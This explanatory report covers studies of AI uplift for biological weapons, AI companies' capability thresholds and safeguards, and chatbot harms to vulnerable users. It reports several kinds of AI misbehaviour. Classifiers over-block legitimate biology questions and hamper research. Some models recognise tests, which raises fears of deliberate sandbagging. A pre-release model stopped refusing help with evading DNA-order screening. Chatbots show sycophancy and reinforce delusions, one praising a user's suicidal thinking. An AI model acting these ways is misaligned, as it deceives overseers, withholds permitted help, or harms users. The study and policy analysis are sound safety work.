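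Amazon's study found no "material" uplift in biology, by a definition the researchers had set in advance. Biology showed the least uplift of the four areas, and only radiological weapons met the definition. Graders judged the model's biology instruction expert-level in 19% of cases. By the lower of their average estimates, a model-assisted biological plan had a 2.6% chance of causing mass casualties. These results seem to conflict with Anthropic's, but Amazon tested a different model on people with much less training, so both could be right.

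Reflection AI ran a much smaller exercise before releasing Beam, its first open-weight model. Ten novices used Beam and ten used a rival open-weight model, Kimi K3, and each had five hours to plan a difficult piece of virology. The Kimi group averaged 6.6 points and the Beam group 0.4, but Reflection says the difference was not statistically significant. Seventeen of the 20 participants scored zero, and one Kimi user scored 56. Without that score, the Kimi group's average would be about 1.1.

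It also concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift, but the exercise can't support that because no group worked with the internet alone. The many scores of zero do suggest that most novices couldn't use either model to produce a usable plan in an afternoon. The score of 56 suggests that an occasional novice might get much further, which matters a good deal when the model is open-weight.

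Nobody carries out the plans in any of these exercises, so a high grade shows only that an expert found the plan convincing. Graders may also be able to guess who had AI help. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, model-assisted answers were longer and contained more step-by-step lists, and a grader who likes answers that look thorough might give them higher grades.

### The laboratory trial

Only one large study has put novices with and without AI into a real laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people from the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to AI models and the internet, and 76 to the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they came to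 the laboratory for four hours a day, five days a week.

The participants attempted five tasks that stand in for parts of the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus that can't reproduce by itself. The other two were a warm-up in handling small amounts of liquid and a measurement task. Participants received goals but no instructions, and nobody would answer technical questions. They had to work out their own methods and choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The AI group could use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the companies' classifiers turned off. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

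Before the trial began, the researchers registered their main measure, the share of participants who completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 participants with access to AI models (5.2%) did so, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The P value for an advantage from AI was 0.759. The table also gives the rates for each task, which come from Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial.

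| Task | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Handling small amounts of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring genetic material | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

AI help came closest to showing a clear benefit in growing cells. The difference between the groups on that task narrowly missed statistical significance overall (P = 0.059) but was significant among the 128 participants who attended nearly every session. The AI group also finished the task about six days sooner. When the researchers split all the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group was ahead on 21 of them.

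#### Why nine successes are hard to read

Only nine people completed the core tasks, so a little luck could have changed which group did better. If two more people in the AI group had succeeded, its success rate would have been 7.8%, higher than the internet group's. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the AI group's success rate to the internet group's runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with anything from the models cutting people's chances of success by about three-quarters to more than doubling them.

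The trial was this imprecise because the tasks turned out harder than expected. Hong and colleagues chose the number of participants by assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would succeed. Experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%, respectively. Given the actual success rates, if the models had doubled the odds of success, raising the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. If they had tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17%, the chance would have been 73%.

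The researchers combined all five tasks in a statistical model that allows for differences in skill between participants. They estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this sort. The 95% credible interval, which has a 95% probability of containing the true value if the model's assumptions hold, is 0.74 to 2.62. For the core sequence, the estimate is 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35.

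The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people succeeded, so it deserves less trust than the registered measure, but it probably describes the evidence better. The models of mid-2025 seem to have helped novices a little, though they may not have helped at all, and they almost certainly did not make novices several times better at laboratory work.

#### Neither safety nor danger

The trial doesn't show that AI is safe. A modest increase in what novices can do may still matter if there are enough of them, and the participants differed from a determined attacker in ways that could hide the effect. They worked for an hourly wage with a completion bonus, and they couldn't study at home. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

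Completing all three core tasks did not show that a participant could make a dangerous virus, because the laboratory was already built and stocked, some tasks were simpler than their real counterparts, and nobody had to combine them into a single project. The virus used in the study is also easier to produce than influenza, according to Active Site.

In the internet group, one in 15 complete beginners finished the core tasks in eight weeks with no AI and no teacher. More than half learned to keep cells alive, which experts had thought depended heavily on personal instruction. This fits Anthropic's suspicion, after its own eight-person pilot, that tacit knowledge is less of an obstacle than many believe.

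#### A pilot at Los Alamos

Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, ran a much smaller study with ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Over three days, the participants tried to get harmless bacteria to produce a protein. Three of the five people with ChatGPT succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If four of the ten would have succeeded with or without ChatGPT, chance alone would put at least three of them in the ChatGPT group about a quarter of the time.

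The paper reports that after a second attempt, four out of five had succeeded with ChatGPT and three out of five without it. The second total is puzzling because the paper describes only one additional success in the internet group, which would make two. Experts had also helped people who got stuck, which makes the groups harder to compare. The researchers' observations from the pilot are more useful than these totals. An early version of the study used a version of ChatGPT that could handle video and sound, and it kept telling people to press a red button on machines that didn't have one.

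### Why laboratory results lag behind question scores

In the laboratory, one failed step can ruin everything that comes after it, whereas a wrong answer on a test loses only the marks for that question. The AI group in the Boston trial was ahead on nearly every small step but finished no more often. This is what one would expect if the AI's help was real but slight and the last steps were very hard.

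Novices also have trouble recognizing bad advice. When participants asked for help assembling DNA, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants with AI submitted their first request for materials sooner than those without it, but their requests were correct about as often.

Tacit knowledge is another reason. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model, probably because a video shows what healthy cells look like and how to hold the equipment. The models could examine photographs, but 40% of the people with AI never uploaded one. During the trial, people with AI came to think it was less helpful than they had first believed, while people without it grew more convinced that it would have helped them.

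Hong and colleagues suggest that tests may overstate how much AI helps an untrained novice, and that their own trial may understate how much it could help a skilled user. The second suggestion is uncertain. Participants had four hours of training in using the models, and those who then used them more did no better at growing cells than those who used them less. That counts against the idea that they just needed more practice, though the participants who used the models more may not have used them well.

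### Newer models

All the laboratory evidence comes from models that are well behind the most capable ones now available. Companies released four new frontier models while the Boston trial was under way, according to Luca Righetti, a co-author of the trial, writing for METR, a research organization that tests AI models. No published laboratory trial with novices has used a model from 2026.

Better models might have changed the result. The models' errors with DNA sequences were computational, and AI has been improving quickly at computation. On a computer-based test of DNA design, three of the open-weight models that Reflection AI examined passed every attempt. But that test checks designs with software and involves no physical DNA, so it doesn't measure how well a novice would do in the lab. High test scores had already led experts to expect much more from the models of 2025 than the trial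 found.

Agents could make a bigger difference if they work reliably. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study with no human participants, tested seven models on specialized biological software. Many scored around 80% at naming the right tool for a job. They did worse when the question was set in a realistic scenario, and most could not run the software with complete consistency. Companies' safeguards also blocked many of the requests. On this evidence, agents can already take over parts of the computer work, but not dependably.

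### Testing novices or experts

Almost every large study has tested novices. Critics think these studies test the wrong people, because people with training should benefit from improving models before novices do. If governments and companies wait for a trial in which novices succeed, they may be warned only after AI has been helping more capable people for some time. Past attacks give this argument some support. Aum Shinrikyo's weapons programs included people with advanced degrees, and the main suspect in the anthrax letters of 2001 was a government biodefense researcher.

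The case for testing novices is mostly that they far outnumber trained biologists. Experts may also have less to gain.

The limited evidence suggests that people who know more biology gain more from AI. Experts in OpenAI's study gained more from GPT-4 than students did, though the difference could easily be due to chance, and experts in a later Anthropic study showed a clearer gain. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more than novices because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. If so, the group to watch may be people who have half the necessary skills and get stuck on something specific, rather than complete beginners or professors. The Boston trial found no sign that more experienced participants gained more from AI, but it was unlikely to find one because it excluded anyone with much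 experience.

No published wet-lab trial seems to have measured uplift among experts. Righetti explains in his METR article that such a trial would be harder to run. Expert teams are difficult to recruit, success is difficult to define when the research is new, and the work needs closer supervision because it could produce something dangerous. Experts also differ from one another much more than beginners do. One solution would be to have each expert do similar tasks with and without AI, as Zhang and colleagues did with their ten non-scientists, and compare each person's results only with their own. Righetti wants researchers to start piloting such studies now.

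### How much uplift is too much

There is no agreed answer on how much AI helps, even for novices, and the conclusion can depend on the measure used. Suppose AI raises someone's chance of success from 1% to 4%. That is a fourfold increase, which sounds far more alarming than an increase of three percentage points. Ratios mislead when the starting chance is close to zero, because the chance can quadruple and still be tiny. But if the outcome is a catastrophe, a rise of three percentage points is serious even though it sounds small.

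Gupta and colleagues propose a single rule for every model. A gain counts as material if it is statistically significant, is at least a tenth of the scale used, and appears both when people plan from scratch with AI and when they use AI to improve an existing plan. An overall finding of dangerous uplift also requires expert-level instruction from the model and a high enough estimated chance that the plans would work, compared with how often real attempts have succeeded.

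Fixing the rule in advance prevents a company from deciding afterward that a worrying number was acceptable. But requiring an increase of a tenth of the scale doesn't suit the worst outcomes. Graders estimate the chance of mass casualties on a scale from 0 to 100%, so a model that raised that chance from 1% to 10% would fall short of the required 10 points, even though it made mass casualties ten times as likely. A stricter standard for that one measure would fix this.

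Reflection AI instead asks whether a new model adds risk beyond existing open-weight models. This makes sense for a single release, because withholding a model does little good if an equally capable one is freely available. But applying the same test to every release could let risk rise gradually, because each model could be slightly more dangerous than the last and would then become part of the baseline for the next.

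Romero-Severson and colleagues doubt that statistical significance should have much of a role, because people vary so much and laboratory studies are so small. They would prefer to start from a specific kind of attacker and record in detail which obstacles AI gets him past and which it doesn't. This would produce more insight per participant, but it would also leave much to the judgment of whoever interprets the notes. Expert judgment can be far off. In the Boston trial, forecasters wrongly expected AI to more than double the success rate.

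In the METR article, Righetti argues for running large trials about every six months and using them to check whether the quicker tests are still informative. The Boston trial cost $1.9 million, less than one leading set of biology questions did, and he says the shortage is of people who can run such a study well. Because beginners' success rates are now known, an increase of, for example, 15 percentage points in a future trial would be much easier to interpret. He wants companies to think ahead about which results should trigger stronger safeguards, and to build those safeguards before a trial shows they are needed.

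His schedule assumes that a company can still tighten its safeguards after a trial finds large uplift. It can if the model runs on its own servers, though the public will have faced a higher risk for some months. It cannot after an open-weight release, so the testing would have to come before the release.

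## What AI companies do to prevent biological misuse

An AI company has to decide how strongly to protect a new model before the public has used it and, in practice, before anyone has tested it with novices in a laboratory. The leading companies make that decision under policies they wrote themselves, which set *capability thresholds*, levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger protections. A company can remove hazardous text from the training data, train the model to refuse, run classifiers on conversations, investigate accounts, and give verified biologists a less restricted version. Each of these measures has failed or has an obvious gap, so companies combine them.

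### The thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for new ones. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a similar pair, High and Critical. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has a single level that also covers radiological and nuclear weapons.

| Threshold | What the model can do | What the company's policy calls for |
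|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Significantly help people with a basic technical background make or obtain, and use, weapons that could cause a catastrophe | Classifiers, controlled exemptions for trusted users, a constant search for weaknesses, and security against theft of the model |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Replace a world-leading specialist, so that a well-funded team can develop and use a new weapon with effects at least as bad as those of Covid-19 | Protections at least as strong, over a wider range of uses, and advice to policymakers on detecting such threats |
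| OpenAI, High | Meaningfully help novices with basic relevant training create known threats | No release until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk |
| OpenAI, Critical | Help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or make a threat from start to finish with no human involved | Safeguards during development as well, and a halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate ones |
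| Google DeepMind | Help attackers with low to medium resources enough to add to expected harm on a severe scale | An argument, reviewed inside the company before general release, that safeguards have made the risk acceptable |

Anthropic's policy binds the company less than it used to. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to keeping its models' risks acceptable whatever its competitors did. Since February 2026, the policy has separated what Anthropic will do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For models past CB-2, for example, Anthropic recommends that developers be able to show that even well-funded attackers couldn't steal the model or reliably get around its safeguards. It doesn't promise to meet that standard if its competitors don't. It argues that if one careful company paused, the least careful ones would set the pace of AI development. That may be right, but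 under the current policy, reaching CB-2 wouldn't by itself oblige Anthropic to stop anything.

### Decisions from July 2025 to November 2026

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run software for a user. According to the product's system card, *ChatGPT agent*, OpenAI treated it as High capability in biology and chemistry even though the company had no "definitive evidence" that it met the definition of that rating. Anthropic had made a similar precautionary decision about Claude Opus 4 two months earlier. Precaution is reasonable because a company can relax a safeguard later but can't take back help it has already given. The High rating has since become routine, and all three models in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* have it.

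The more contentious decisions now concern the upper thresholds. According to *CB Threat Models*, an unofficial summary by hugobowne, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed CB-1, partly because it could save even experts a lot of time. Anthropic went further in its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, writing that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but it still concluded that the model had not reached CB-2.

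Those two statements are compatible under CB-2's wording because a model can greatly speed up a well-funded team's work without replacing the rare specialist the team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic had adopted that wording only two weeks earlier, on May 26, 2026, to "better track the threat model of concern". According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a third-party record of the change, the earlier version focused on help to moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Under that version, Anthropic would have found it harder to explain why Mythos 5 did not meet the threshold.

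Anthropic calls the revision a clarification, and there is a case for it, since almost any good research tool helps an expert team somewhat. But Anthropic rewrote the threshold shortly before announcing that a model hadn't crossed it, so the company will have trouble persuading outsiders that the threshold constrains it.

Anthropic again decided in November that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not reached CB-2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi quotes results from an exercise in which participants had 16 hours to work on a difficult problem with the model. One version involved bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and 13 of the 16 people who tried it said they couldn't have finished in time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the participants' reports without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. But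 graders have not scored any report so far above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model tended to overrate how original its ideas were.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol the same month and rated both High, but not Critical, in biology and chemistry. It asked two leading experts in pandemic science to try to get dangerous ideas from a version of Astra without safeguards. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes their verdict that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into new threats. This is only partly reassuring, because the experts imitated an attacker without specialized knowledge and asked short, open-ended questions, while the Critical threshold is partly about what a model could do for an expert.

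### Why the thresholds rest on judgment

At OpenAI, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a safety review before each stage of a model's life, from training to use by employees to public release, with possible oversight by a committee of the OpenAI foundation's board. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting its safety framework in August 2026, although Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) still cited the April 2025 version in late October. Darth Sahara (2026) reports in a Russian news article, *OpenAI расформировала свою команду по экстремальным рискам ИИ*, that OpenAI dissolved its extreme-risk team and divided the team's work, including biology,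 among other units.

Whoever decides whether a model has reached a threshold has to interpret words such as "significantly" and "meaningfully". The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes the High threshold for not specifying whether a model must enable 0.01% of novices to create a threat or all of them, a 10,000-fold difference. The blogger thezvi agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2 but wants the company to state what result would have changed its mind. Similarly, Turner quotes OpenAI's admission that it has no threshold yet for a worrying result on one of its newer tests, which measures how much of a simulated laboratory project a model can do alone.

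Anthropic responds that the field is moving too fast for it to specify in advance which tests it will rely on. The Boston laboratory trial partly supports this. A company that had committed to a score on written biology questions would have warned about models that then gave novices little or no help in the laboratory. But without any advance commitment, a company that stands to make money from a release can decide afterward what its own results mean.

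Applying a numerical threshold can still require judgment. On October 30, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, a version of GPT-6 Astra for biology and drug development. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that it scored 78.3% on a test of knowledge relevant to biological risk, just below OpenAI's indicative threshold of 80% for High. The score was 85% when OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer. OpenAI used the higher figure, which is the more cautious choice because a model can refuse questions it could have answered correctly.

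Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. OpenAI found more signs of such recognition in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic found that its 5.2 models more often voiced suspicion that they were being tested than other recent Claude models did. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi worries about "sandbagging", where a model deliberately does worse than it could. He doubts that GPT-6.2 deserves a Critical rating in biology but isn't confident of this.

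### Removing hazardous text from training data

The earliest safeguard is to keep dangerous material out of a model's training data. A company runs a classifier over the text, discards what it flags, and trains the model on the rest.

Anthropic's *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025) reports that filtering lowered a model's accuracy on questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss of useful abilities. Guessing would score 25%, so filtering cut the model's margin over guessing by a third. The model knew little about these weapons even without filtering, so the experiment doesn't show how filtering would affect a model that knows a lot.

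O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) reported stronger results in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, small by current standards, on filtered data. The models did poorly on questions about biological threats but matched unfiltered models on unrelated subjects, and filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training. They still did poorly on the threat questions after considerable further training on hazardous text, which someone might use to try to restore the missing knowledge. But the models could use dangerous information when it was supplied in the prompt, so a filtered model with a search tool may recover part of what its developer removed.

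Filtering also removes the same knowledge for everyone, so a company can't give a vaccine researcher information it withholds from an attacker without training a second model. OpenAI, by contrast, made GPT-Rosalind-6 from GPT-6 Astra without retraining, changing only what the model would answer and who could use it. This was possible because the biology was already in the underlying model.

### Training models to refuse

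Companies also train models to recognize and decline harmful requests. This safeguard costs almost nothing to run because the model itself refuses, but it can weaken unintentionally from one version to the next.

Before GPT-6.2 Astra was released, SecureBio tested whether it would help users evade the checks that companies run on orders for synthetic DNA (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). With the classifiers turned off, earlier OpenAI models had refused every such request, but an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1% of them. SecureBio got access on October 26 and reported the problem four days later. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every request. Versions with full production safeguards had blocked all the requests throughout, so the public was never exposed to the weakness.

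The classifiers worked as intended, as a second layer behind the model's own refusals. But those refusals matter whenever the classifiers fail or a company turns them off for a trusted customer. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), OpenAI also found that both GPT-6.2 models were initially worse than GPT-6 Astra at resisting attempts to get around their rules, and it adjusted what they refuse.

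### Classifiers

According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic writes a "constitution", a set of rules that describes in detail what to allow and what to block, and uses it to develop training examples for its biology classifier. Requests that trigger Claude Fable 5's classifier go to Claude Opus 5, which has less knowledge of biology. The user still gets an answer, but a less capable one.

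The best published figures come from *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), in which Anthropic's own researchers tested 10,000 machine-written attempts to get a model to give forbidden help with weapons. Of these, 86% succeeded without classifiers and 4.4% with them. The classifiers raised the refusal rate for ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. In a later public challenge, people still got past the classifiers.

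The extra computing required has since fallen a lot. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs a light check on every exchange and a more demanding one only on those that look suspicious. The system needed about a fortieth of the computing of an earlier design and refused 0.05% of real traffic. The refusals don't fall evenly on all users, so some face a higher rate than this. If, for example, biology made up 1% of the traffic and all the refusals fell there, the system would refuse 5% of biology questions.

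Safeguards against misuse can severely limit biologists' use of a model. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, including many from people who wanted to understand a lab result or learn the subject. Anthropic says it knew this would frustrate people and that the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months. In August 2026 it retrained the classifier, which reduced the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85% in its tests. Biology blocks fell by about another 40% between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). If Fable 5.1 blocked about as much as the retrained Fable 5, roughly 9% of the original blocks would remain.

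Anthropic has given only these relative figures, so outsiders can't tell what share of harmless biology questions Fable still blocks. Even a perfect classifier would leave professionals without help on much of their work, because Anthropic blocks it on purpose. Fable still hands over requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes it unusable for professional biology research and drug development. Anthropic gives two examples of why dangerous research is hard to separate from beneficial research. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on the toxic parts of snake venom.

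### Account review

An investigator can review everything an account has done, not just the single request that a classifier checks. This helps investigators identify people who split a project into harmless-looking questions. They can also distinguish a student who asked one odd question from a group that has been working toward something for months.

It also means a lot of work for few real cases. Suppose that out of 10 million biology conversations, 10 are malicious, and that a classifier catches all 10 but also flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. Investigators would have to sort through about 10,000 false alarms to find the 10 malicious conversations. They need other clues, such as who pays for the account, where the user seems to be and whether an institution will vouch for them.

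Anthropic drew this conclusion from the five cases it disclosed in September 2026. In a passage quoted by Bettelheim and Owens, it writes that safe access to such material will require "account and institutional signals to verify user legitimacy", and that it must retain data to identify misuse. Users therefore lose some privacy, since a company can't review conversations it hasn't kept. Bans also don't always last, and the platform operator in one of the five cases soon returned.

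### Verified access for biologists

Under verified access, a company decides what help to give based on who is asking rather than what they ask. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products use the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while organizations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

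OpenAI has a similar arrangement for GPT-Rosalind, whose customers include Amgen and Moderna. According to Infobae, an organization must show that it has a legitimate mission in the life sciences, a credible use for the model and control over who uses it. A qualified person must also review the model's results before they inform experiments or publications. GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% of the questions on a test about biological risk, up from 1.8% for the previous version, GPT-Rosalind-5.5. GPT-6 Astra, the model available to the public, refused 29.2%.

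The companies' access programs leave many scientists waiting for stronger models. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a model restricted to qualified scientists, research institutes and government partners with strong security. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the company's standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for researchers doing beneficial work. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* offers research projects up to $50,000 in credits but, for now, limits biologists and chemists to the weaker Opus models. Anthropic is also developing a program with the US government to give life scientists access to stronger ones.

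Nobody has published an estimate of how much research these restrictions delay. GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 61.3% on tasks supplied by working scientists, compared with 44.0% for the previous version, so researchers who have to use the older model are probably at a disadvantage. The scores are only a rough indication, because they are OpenAI's own results and don't measure discoveries. The restrictions probably burden small laboratories and independent scientists most, because they have no compliance staff to prepare an application.

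Verification also can't establish what someone intends. The government researcher suspected of sending the 2001 anthrax letters might well have passed an institutional check. But verified access does keep out anonymous novices, and it gives investigators a name and an employer if something looks wrong.

### Outside testers

Outside testers can check a company's claims before release, and SecureBio's testing of GPT-6.2 Astra shows that these checks can change the product. SecureBio also tested a version with no biological safeguards, to measure what the model could do if every protection failed. A version with only the classifiers turned off scored about 61% on questions about practical virology, around three points above GPT-6 Astra and far above the experts' average. The new model did worse on other biology tests, and SecureBio found no "distinct step change". This finding gives some independent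 support to OpenAI's decision not to change the model's biology rating.

The UK AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design tested the model underlying Mythos 5.2 before release, according to Help Net Security. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI has a $50,000 bounty program in which vetted applicants try to break the company's biological safeguards.

Outside tests have errors and limits. In October, OpenAI corrected one of SecureBio's published scores for GPT-6 Astra from 61.6% to 59.2%, because the model could search the web during the test and the comparison models could not. SecureBio chose its own methods for GPT-6.2 Astra, but it had only 18 days from first access to final report. Testers also depend on the company for access to unreleased models. They can report a problem, as SecureBio did, but the company decides whether to fix it and when to release the model.

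### Open-weight models

Most of these safeguards apply only when people use a model through a company's service. Someone who downloads an open-weight model doesn't have to run the company's classifiers, has no account for the company to ban and doesn't need to apply for verified access. The downloaded model is still trained to refuse some requests, but a user can alter it to weaken those refusals.

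Reflection AI trained its open-weight model Beam to refuse harmful requests, even though users can modify the model. The company reports that, averaged over many kinds of harm, Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones. These figures describe the model as released. They are useful for ordinary users, most of whom will never modify it, but they are little help in assessing the risk from a determined attacker, who has a reason to modify it.

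Whether a company can withdraw its model also affects how cautious it needs to be. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* describes biological misuse as relatively low-stakes for models that stay on a company's servers, because small incidents would probably come first and the company could then shut off access. Relying on this is reasonable for many kinds of misuse but riskier in biology, where the first successful attack could be a large one. With an open-weight model, the company can't shut off access at all, because nobody can recall the copies.

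Data filtering is the main exception, since a user can't unlock knowledge that a model never learned. The results of O'Brien and colleagues therefore matter more to open-weight developers than to companies that can rely on classifiers. An attacker could still give a filtered model the missing documents or use an unfiltered model instead, so filtering new models protects much less once any capable unfiltered model is freely available.

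Safeguards on hosted models may do more to delay dangerous help than to prevent it. The length of the delay depends on how quickly open-weight models catch up, and they already outscore experts on written questions about laboratory work with pathogens. The delay helps if others use it to build defenses that don't depend on the model. RAND, as quoted by Hindustan Times, warns that no single safeguard can stop someone from using AI to try to develop a weapon, and recommends adding controls on materials. Leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have asked the US government to require screening of synthetic DNA orders, which would apply to buyers regardless of which model they had used.

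## How chatbots harm their users and how the harm is counted

Safeguards against AI-assisted bioweapons mostly try to keep knowledge from people who might misuse it. When a chatbot harms its own user, the way it responds is often a bigger problem than the facts it supplies. For example, it may go along with a delusion or keep chatting warmly with someone who urgently needs help from another person. Researchers can reproduce several of these failures with simulated users, and newer models generally do better in their tests. They know much less about how many real users are harmed, and even less about how many of those users would have been safe without the chatbot.

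### Agreement with false or hopeless beliefs

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user. Experts warn in TIME that it can reinforce distorted thinking in more vulnerable people, though many people find it merely irritating. Someone with distorted beliefs may need a listener who gently doubts that strangers are sending him secret signals, or who disagrees that he is a burden on his family.

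In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, published in *Nature Medicine*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested how nine chatbots respond to vulnerable users. A language model played a user with one of five vulnerabilities: depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) or insecure attachment. The simulated user also had one of six aims, such as winning agreement or playing down symptoms, and talked with a chatbot for up to ten turns. The researchers ran every combination of vulnerability, aim and chatbot three times, for a total of 810 conversations. Another model scored the chatbots' replies from 1 (no concerning behavior) to 10 (clearly harmful).

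Replies scored worst when the simulated user had psychosis or mania and best when the user had OCD. The chatbots also did better with simulated healthy adults who had the same six aims. The researchers conclude that support harmless to most people can strengthen the thinking behind a particular illness. For instance, reassurance comforts most people, but someone with OCD may keep seeking it, which sustains the compulsion.

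The researchers also tested whether one bad reply leads to others. They took conversations that had gone wrong, replaced the chatbot's first seriously concerning reply with a safer one, and let the conversation continue. The chatbot's later replies were less concerning, and the difference was still detectable five turns later. A chatbot therefore seems to keep agreeing partly because it has already agreed.

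Newer models generally scored better than older ones from the same company, except for xAI's Grok. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best average, 1.02, followed by GPT-5 with 3.02. Because Claude models had also played the users and done the scoring, the researchers retested Sonnet with GPT-5 in both roles, and its score worsened to 1.9. They still rank Sonnet first, but the GPT-5 score they compare it with came from the Claude-run test, so the gap between the two models is uncertain.

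Clinicians also rated some of the exchanges. Their ratings correlated at 0.49 with the automated scores and at 0.41 with one another. The automated judge was about as reliable as a single clinician, which is a fairly low standard given how little the clinicians agreed.

Simulated users may not behave like real ones. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) used real transcripts from 18 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. They gave various models 589 excerpts and had each model write the next reply. Every model produced fewer delusional and sycophantic replies than the original transcripts contained, but hardly any eliminated them.

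Some of that improvement probably doesn't come from better models. GPT-4o had written most of the original replies, yet when the researchers ran it again, its new replies were also much better than those in the transcripts. The researchers had deliberately chosen conversations that went badly, so a new attempt by the same model would tend to look better. The original chatbot may also have had features that the test left out, such as memory of earlier conversations. Comparing newer models with the rerun of GPT-4o is a fairer measure of progress than comparing them with the transcripts.

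### Protections that weaken over long conversations

A chatbot writes each reply by continuing the conversation so far. After a hundred messages that treat a delusion as real, another such message is a natural continuation, and the model's safety training has to overcome all of that context.

Several tests have found that chatbots do worse in longer conversations. Futurism describes one in which researchers used teenagers' accounts, with parental controls where companies offered them. The chatbots did fairly well in brief exchanges about openly stated problems, but their performance fell "dramatically" in longer ones. Moore and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 gave more delusional replies when it was given more of the earlier conversation. In the Nature Medicine test, scores worsened as conversations went on, most steeply for mania and psychosis. That test probably exaggerates the effect, because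 the simulated users were instructed to steer the chatbot toward a failure, and the conversation ended once they succeeded.

But one study shows that a chatbot's protections don't have to weaken over a very long conversation. Researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London tested five models with a persona called Lee, whose casual interest in the idea that reality is a simulation grew into a delusion over 116 turns. IBTimes UK's *Grok Told Delusional User Suicide Was 'Readiness'* reports that Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4o all reinforced his beliefs, and Grok even praised his suicidal thinking. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 recognized that he was in trouble. 404 Media adds that the safer models became more cautious as the conversation got longer. Luke Nicholls, who led the study, takes this as proof that the danger comes from companies' choices and not from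 the technology. The study used only one persona, which is a small basis for ranking models.

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable in long conversations. The company built the test itself from cases it expected to be difficult, so the figure doesn't measure how often ordinary long conversations go wrong.

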